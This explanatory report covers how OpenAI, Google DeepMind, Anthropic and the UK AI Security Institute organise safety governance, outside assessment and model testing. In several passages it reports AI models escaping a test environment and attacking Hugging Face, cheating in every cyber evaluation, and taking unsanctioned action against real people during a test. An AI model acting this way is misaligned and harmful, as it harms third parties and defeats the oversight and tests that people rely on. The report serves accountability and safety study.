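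OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023, under Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT. It tested models for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, skill at persuading people, and the ability to act on their own. It rated each danger from low to critical. Under the safety framework OpenAI published that December, the company would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, and would stop developing one that still rated critical.

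The team sent its results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, which advised OpenAI's leaders. The leaders made these decisions, and the board could reverse them. OpenAI moved Madry to research on reasoning in July 2024, and in December 2025 it was advertising for a new head of preparedness. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle the problem through its rules for users and its guidelines for model behaviour.

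### AGI Readiness and Brundage's reasons for leaving

By 2024 Brundage was senior adviser for AGI readiness and led the AGI Readiness team, which seems to have taken over much of the earlier policy research. He advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready to handle much more powerful AI.

Brundage left in October 2024 and explained why in a long public post. He no longer had time for research he thought important, and he expected some of it to have more effect if it came from outside the industry. He found OpenAI's limits on publishing too restrictive, although he accepted that companies need some limits and had helped write OpenAI's. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake. *OpenAI Exodus Continues* quotes him as saying he would have "more of an ability to publish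 freely and more independence" in the non-profit sector.

Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. Newspapers treated this as an attack on the company, but he added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial. He did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing any particular finding. His complaint applies to policy research in any AI company. An employee who concludes that the government should regulate the company more strictly may have trouble publishing that conclusion, and may have more trouble getting people to believe a milder one. Brundage has since founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

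OpenAI broke up Brundage's team when he left. The economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the others joined other teams. OpenAI said it supported Brundage's decision and that he could have a wider influence as an independent researcher. Its statement does not explain why the team could not continue under someone else. Rosie Campbell, a team member who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and the governance of AI agents, resigned about a month later because she could not see a place for such work inside the company.

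### Mission Alignment

Some of AGI Readiness's projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Altman had announced on 25 September 2024. Joshua Achiam led it and reported to Altman. Its six or seven staff explained OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the likely effects of AI to employees and the public. According to Data Phoenix, the team also checked whether the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission.

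This team lasted less than a year and a half. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved all seven of the team's employees elsewhere. Achiam became "chief futurist", a job studying how the world will change as AI advances. OpenAI said, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, that Mission Alignment had been a support unit and that the whole company now did its work. That is reasonable for explaining the mission to new staff, but less convincing for checking whether the company follows it, because managers would then be checking themselves.

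### The position in late 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under its research management. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the teams now answer to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left the company. His work had included alignment and testing for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head.

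In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that different senior staff are responsible for different risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI says they all report to Jain. The remaining dispute is over whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

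| Team | Dates | Main kind of work | Answered to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research | In place by 2018 | Deployment decisions and society's readiness | Head of policy, at first | Much of the work passed to AGI Readiness |
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Development | The chief scientist, who co-led it | Merged into general research |
| Preparedness | From October 2023 | Deployment decisions, with some power over development | Company leaders, through the Safety Advisory Group; later the head of safety | Split by subject; OpenAI says it still exists |
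| AGI Readiness | By 2024 to October 2024 | Society's readiness and the company's own | Advised executives and the board | Broken up |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Society's readiness and company culture | Altman | Broken up |

Work on deployment decisions has lasted best. OpenAI still tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release, regardless of what the team responsible is called. Work on development has also continued, although the researchers no longer have a team with its own promised share of computing power. Research on society's readiness has fared worst. Only the economic research clearly kept its own team, and Achiam's new role covers some of the rest.

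OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, fits this pattern. It divides the company's safety work into containing models during research, testing and monitoring them during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release, all of which concern development or deployment. One likely reason is that OpenAI needs test results before it can release a model. Another is that laws in the European Union and California now require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, but nobody requires them to assess whether society is ready for their products.

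### Whether spreading safety staff out makes them stronger

Supporters of spreading safety staff through the company argue that staff who work alongside the people building the models hear about problems sooner and can change how a model is trained, whereas a separate team might only test the finished product. The sycophantic GPT-4o update supports this view, because OpenAI's own researchers could have built the test that its release process lacked.

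The argument against this arrangement is that safety staff answer to managers who also want to finish the model on time. Constantin also objects that no single team now looks at catastrophic risk as a whole. The Hugging Face attack shows why that could matter. It combined hacking skill, bad conduct and weak containment, and a specialist in any one of these could have missed how they fitted together. Jain oversees all the specialists and could combine their findings, but has many other duties. Outsiders can also notice more easily when a company denies resources to a named team than when it gradually gives less time to safety work spread across ten teams.

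Neither side has much evidence. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among the companies it graded for risk assessment, because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. That counts against the idea that years of reorganisation had ruined the company's testing, but the index came out in July, too early to show any effect of that month's changes. The history of Superalignment weakens the other side's case, because it was a separate team with a famous leader and a public promise of resources, and it still lost the argument over computing power.

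Who can stop a release probably matters more. Since OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the Safety and Security Committee of its non-profit foundation has been able to require precautions or halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had used its authority to delay releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, accepts this as limited evidence that the non-profit is trying to do its job. But the committee depends on the company's staff to tell it what is wrong, so a weaker safety team would also weaken the committee.

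### Four outside assessors

Outsiders can give the committee a second opinion. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. But Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Apollo therefore wants assessors to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

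In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar commitment. Before the arrangement began, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of violations of its rules on handling information, and did not link the firings to METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, using access the company had given her for recruiting. She had asked the IT staff to remove that access, but they had not.

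OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even a justified dismissal could make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor, and assessors need staff to tell them where to look.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Their first assessments concentrate on training and internal use.

| Assessor | What it examines | Form |
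|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and later the systems that monitor models | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
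| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks like contract work, which may still make the models safer but is a poor substitute for an audit.

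Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce, and it approves the staff who take part. Those staff can read the models' raw reasoning and some internal tests. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee.

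Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups can say publicly how such cuts affected their conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

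OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publishing their findings. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because early publication can help attackers, but there is much less reason to delay a finding about how the company makes decisions.

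Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Anthropic has given METR staff broader access.

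The critics are right about the promise, but the four groups will still see much more than outside testers usually do. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results, which may be the most serious restriction. If Apollo is right that some of the worst dangers arise before release, the public most needs an independent account of models like these. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings, including those it cannot publish.

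## Google DeepMind and Anthropic: two ways to place governance staff in a company

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has a small team that tests models for dangerous abilities, advises on regulation and plans for more powerful AI. This team works alongside a separate team of technical safety researchers. Anthropic, which builds Claude, has put the staff who test the limits of its models into an institute with economists and social scientists, but keeps alignment research and policy outside it. At both companies, people outside these groups decide whether to release a model.

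### Dafoe's team at Google DeepMind

DeepMind was interested in these questions before it had the team. In October 2017 it launched DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit that studied subjects such as fairness, privacy and the economic effects of AI. Dafoe became an informal adviser to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, while he was still running the Centre for the Governance of AI. He joined the company around 2021, and his title is director of frontier safety and governance, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile, *Allan Dafoe*.

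In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that the team was quite small and had three parts. The frontier safety staff test large general-purpose models for dangerous abilities, forecast when new dangerous abilities will appear, and work out how to manage the risks. The frontier governance staff advise on norms, regulations and institutions, especially where these affect safety. The frontier planning staff try to foresee what more powerful AI will bring and advise the company and the public about it.

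Only part of this is governance research in the usual sense, since testing a model is technical work. But having one director for both makes sense, because a test result is of little use until somebody has decided which results should delay a release. The testing work led to Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which covers its most capable models.

Most of Google DeepMind's technical research on catastrophic risk happens in the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Two of its members describe its work in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). The team used to avoid working on problems with current Gemini models because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now works closely with the staff who train Gemini, because it expects the AI that speeds up AI research to resemble today's models.

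The technical team also did much of the work on the first version of the framework, published in May 2024. Since then, many more teams across Google have contributed, and the framework has expanded to cover misalignment and manipulation. So neither Dafoe's team nor the technical team owns it, and safety and governance staff are much less clearly separated in practice than on an organisation chart.

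A separate body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). A Responsibility and Safety Council reviews ethics and safety assessments and monitors new risks across teams (Google DeepMind, 2025). An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers at Google and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet, advises on longer-term questions. Google's description of the Launch Review forum does not name its members, so outsiders cannot tell whether Dafoe or anyone from the technical safety team has a vote.

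### The Anthropic Institute and the rest of Anthropic

Anthropic reorganised its researchers in 2026, launching the Anthropic Institute on 11 March, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the institute's initial size at around 30 people. Co-founder Jack Clark leads it.

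The Institute combines three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do, for example in hacking. The Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team studies its effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic also planned to forecast AI progress and study how powerful AI will affect the legal system. The Institute's early recruits included Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, for the legal work, and the economist Anton Korinek. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined to connect the economic research with the training of models.

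The Public Policy team, under Sarah Heck, remains separate from the Institute. It works on subjects where Anthropic already has a position, including safety and transparency rules, export controls and energy prices. The separation should make the Institute's research more credible, because an economist who finds that AI is destroying jobs does not have to fit the finding into a lobbying campaign. However, both groups still belong to Anthropic. The company promised that the Institute would report candidly on what it learns, but did not say that the Institute could publish over the company's objection.

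Alignment research also remains outside the Institute. Some alignment researchers check the company's own safety claims. For example, Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) saw a draft of that review.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's safety framework. Under the version in force for most of 2025, staff reported test results to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of applying the policy. Those two decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. Before a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

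The trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board. They cannot veto a release themselves, but they can appoint directors who would overrule or replace the chief executive. That is slow compared with the time it takes to release a model. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

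### One threshold at each company

Both companies have a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Such a model could leave less time to solve safety problems, and anyone who stole it could use it to build something more dangerous. The threshold is therefore a useful case for comparing how the two companies use measurements to make decisions.

Google staff start by running what Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls early warning evaluations, before a new model's first outside release. To assess the danger that a model will speed up AI research, they can also look at how fast Google's own research is going. Testers usually have to allow for outsiders who will try harder than they did to bring out a dangerous ability, but Google does not expect anyone to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does itself.

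Staff set an alert threshold below the critical level to give themselves time to react. If a model reaches the threshold, they judge how close it is to the critical level, with help from outside experts if needed, and draw up a response. They may add safeguards or, if they decide that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, move the threshold instead. Moving the threshold is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but the same staff could also do it to put off an unwelcome decision.

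If the model has reached the critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a particular use. An "appropriate governance function" must then accept the remaining risk before Google can release the model or use it for high-risk work inside the company. For releases this is presumably the Launch Review forum, though the framework does not name it. Its governance section is one paragraph long and names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls that section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

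Google aims to inform governments if a model at the critical level poses a material risk to public safety that Google has not dealt with. If Google thinks its safeguards are good enough, it need not tell a government directly that the model crossed the threshold, though the public may learn of it from a safety report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) put the company below the threshold. It found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work. The report's chapters on weapons, hacking and manipulation have sections on independent outside testing, but its assessment of AI research does not.

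Anthropic came much closer to its threshold. In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered the models it had on 15 July, it estimated that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

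METR read both versions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

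| Step | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures | Frontier safety staff and other teams across Google | The company's own researchers |
| Who interprets the result | Internal experts, with outsiders if needed | The company, with METR as an outside reviewer |
| Who decides on release | The Launch Review forum | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy |
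| Who learns of it | The public, through a safety report; governments, if a serious risk remains | The board and the trust, under the 2025 policy; METR; the public, with some passages removed |

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter for safety, but it matters for governance because the company that measured the number also chose how to describe it, and would have faced questions about its precautions if the number had been slightly higher. Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed that the two versions differed without seeing the private one. Google's finding may be just as close to the threshold or far from it, and outsiders have much less information to judge by.

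Google's rules for misuse also make its decisions depend on its competitors. When Google assesses a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for instance, it can take into account whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. If they do, one more release adds little risk, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google concedes in the framework that some precautions protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

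### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, as Dario Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic said it uses outsiders because it wants to be publicly accountable, but publishing some of the evidence about its models would help criminals or competitors. An outside evaluator can see that evidence and tell the public what it implies.

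Anthropic gave the six members of the METR team equipment and a place to work (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

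METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. The company can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it set in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged communications and details of how the models are built, according to *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (Sizov, 2026, in Ukrainian). METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic had it remove and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information itself.

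METR's largest assessment so far had looser terms, which favoured Anthropic, the company being assessed. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

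They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old rate, which is again too close to 2 to be sure whether the true figure is above or below 2.

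Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and according to METR it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason in principle, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same, but the same reason applies to nearly everything a sceptic would want to check. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table describing the evidence it could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to take METR's word for what it implies.

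Even so, METR now sees more than it did at the start of the year. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and written answers to more than two dozen questions. A company can choose its words in written answers, but an evaluator in its office can ask follow-up questions and compare what different people say. The next test is whether METR's reports under the October terms include more of the evidence.

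### Whether governance researchers should work inside companies

Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours two reasons for moving to DeepMind. As an outside adviser he had some influence on Hassabis and Legg, but inside the company he would understand the decisions they faced and could advise many other people. He also thinks a few individuals have great influence at critical moments in history, so it is worth helping leaders who are careful, competent and wise. He considers Hassabis and Legg impressive on all three counts.

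Some evidence suggests that insiders have influence. Google now uses probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. Installing them required slow changes to many parts of Google's software, and Shah and Farquhar say the Frontier Safety Framework helped the company start well before it needed the probes. They are judging a framework their own team worked on, but the claim is specific and plausible. An outside researcher who published the method could not have installed it in Gemini.

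Governance staff inside a company do not always get their way, however. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised governments that it would be open about such risks. When Fortune (2025) asked whether American or British government testers had seen the model, Google would not answer directly. Dafoe's team had existed for years by then, and the framework for almost a year. Google has since become more open. It published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that November, and its report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long. Public criticism, new laws and persuasion by its own staff may all have helped, but outsiders cannot separate their effects.

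Dafoe's second reason is weaker, partly because his own research counts against it. As an academic he studied how far people control technological change, and concluded that a new technology only makes new choices possible, while "military economic competition" forces people to take them. If that is right, a wise chief executive may have little room to slow down while less careful rivals press ahead. Dafoe could reply that leaders have the most room at critical moments, when an adviser matters most. But that only helps if the leaders he trusts are still in charge then, and if he would notice when they no longer deserved his trust. He joined partly out of admiration for them, so he is not in the best position to judge that.

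Limits on publication are a more everyday drawback. Shah and Farquhar write that most of DeepMind's work on safeguards for its frontier models is unpublished, as is its recent work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can spot mistakes. Secrecy can stop attackers from learning how a safeguard works, but it also keeps other developers from adopting Google's methods, which then protect only Google's users.

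The same safety team has also produced research that everyone can use. It helped the research group Epoch develop a way to combine many benchmarks into one index of AI capability, mainly to detect an acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic made its own version of the index, and METR used that version in an outside check to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

METR's work at Anthropic weakens the argument that researchers must join a company to learn what happens inside it. METR's staff do not work for Anthropic, but they read its private Risk Report, interviewed its employees and publicly disagreed with the company. An employee would have had trouble publishing the same disagreement. However, METR cannot install a safeguard or redesign a training method, so there is a stronger case for joining a company to influence its work than to learn about it.

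*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the October announcement, answers no. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

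METR's later reports answer part of this criticism. Evaluators unwilling to embarrass Anthropic would be unlikely to have written that it might already have crossed its own threshold, or that it had removed most of their best evidence. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive losing Anthropic's cooperation. The complaint about staff numbers is harder to answer, since two and a half people cannot follow everything at a company whose research is speeding up. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access is not enough without expertise and tests that other people can repeat.

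Giving outside evaluators access also creates a security risk. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public AI models, and they later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. As evaluators learn more about unreleased models, they become more attractive targets, and a serious leak would give companies a reason to restrict access again.

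Gyges's point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation. If it concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could say so publicly but could not stop the release.

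## Government institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States and China

Britain, the United States and China each have a body that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but none of the three can stop a company from releasing a model. The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a ministry. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to an agency that develops technical standards. The nearest Chinese equivalent is an association of universities, laboratories and think-tanks. Other officials in the United States and China have ways to block a release, but nobody in Britain has a clear power to do so.

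### From safety institute to security institute

The British institute began as a taskforce that the government set up in 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. The government said at the time that the institute would not be a regulator or decide what the regulations should be.

The AI Security Institute grew quickly. According to its progress reports, it took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and began testing models before their release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests. It now has £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its annual budget is roughly seven times what the Centre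 for the Governance of AI spent in 2025. It pays less than AI companies do, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. It published a research agenda in May, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

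The change of name seems to have affected how ministers justified the institute more than what its researchers did. The institute still studies alignment, meaning how to keep AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals, and control, meaning how to oversee a system safely even if it is somewhat misaligned. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, whose total funding had reached £27 million, announced grants to 60 outside research projects.

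### What the institute studies

The AI Security Institute describes its purpose on its home page as research "to enable advanced AI governance". Much of its work is therefore technical AI governance in the sense used here, although its alignment research would fit just as well in a company's safety team. Other staff measure how much AI helps with cyberattacks, test safeguards against misuse, and study how AI changes people's opinions.

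Some of its results help show what a rule could achieve. In 2026 the institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. The best open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A government that restricts a dangerous closed model may therefore gain only a few months before a similar model is freely available, though those months could be enough to repair important software.

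In October 2026 the institute tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biological tools from limited published information. This matters for policy because some developers try to prevent misuse by giving such tools only to approved scientists, which is much less effective if an agent can make a copy from the scientific paper.

The institute has also found reasons to be careful with test scores. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations. It has also shown that a model's measured ability rises when testers let it use more computing power. A law restricting models that score above a threshold would therefore have to specify how testers run the test, or companies could stay below the threshold by testing with less computing power.

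Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026, during the routine cyber evaluation mentioned earlier, in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access, AI agents took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and investigated why the model had behaved as it did. In October it described changes to its security and acknowledged that work remained. Governments that want to test dangerous abilities evidently need containment as good as they would expect from a company.

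### How findings reach ministers

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute measure risks, while ministers and policy officials propose rules and Parliament passes laws. But the institute's Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, shares its findings with British officials, as well as AI companies and allied governments, according to the recruitment notice *Expression of Interest*.

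Jade Leung connected the two sides as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announces her new posts as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which preserve part of the connection. The Taskforce is a separate unit at the centre of government. Its head is Ollie Ilott, a former director of the institute, whose appointment Civil Service World reported in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

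The institute can also write to the prime minister, as its directors did at the end of November 2026 in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their main conclusion that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors were highly uncertain about this. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

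Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and cited it to a parliamentary committee the same day. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement that people must keep control of AI systems. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. This is a fast route from technical advice to government policy, although Burnham may already have wanted to act and found the letter useful support.

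It also takes the institute somewhat beyond measurement. In October the institute published its views on the technical practices that AI companies most urgently need, and now it will help draft standards. Its experience of testing should make those standards more realistic. But if governments adopt them, the institute may be testing companies against rules it helped write, and may be slower to notice when a rule is badly designed.

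### The test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, the institute published a report on the hacking abilities of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The report illustrates what a government tester can establish and what it has to leave to the company.

The AI Security Institute tested the models on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated company network built for testing attacks. The institute's earlier ranges contained a weakness planted for models to find, but Zero Energy did not, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that staff spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

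| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help. Until April, no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that staff had expected the new range "to hold for a lot longer".

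The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in November. Outside confirmation is still useful because a company might misjudge its own model. But the institute and OpenAI agreed, so the case does not show what would happen if the institute thought a company's rating was too low.

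The test's conditions limit the conclusions it supports. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also ran the models without their safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models.

Removing the safeguards made sense for measuring ability. After these results, OpenAI can hardly argue that the models are safe because they cannot hack. The public version's safety depends on its safeguards, which this test did not examine.

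The institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, several days before the launch, and published the results about two weeks after it. OpenAI could therefore have learned the results in time to act on them, but it alone decided whether the model was ready. The institute could not have ordered a delay or stronger safeguards, and it could test the model only because OpenAI had provided it.

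### Whether the institute should have legal powers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri regard this dependence on goodwill as a weakness. The institute relies on access to the best models before release, and they think this access has come under threat. A company can also leave it unclear to the public whether it has cooperated, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Guardrails for growth*, a report published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI policy. One is the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models. Others concern independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports, controls on how companies use models internally, and a power to stop.

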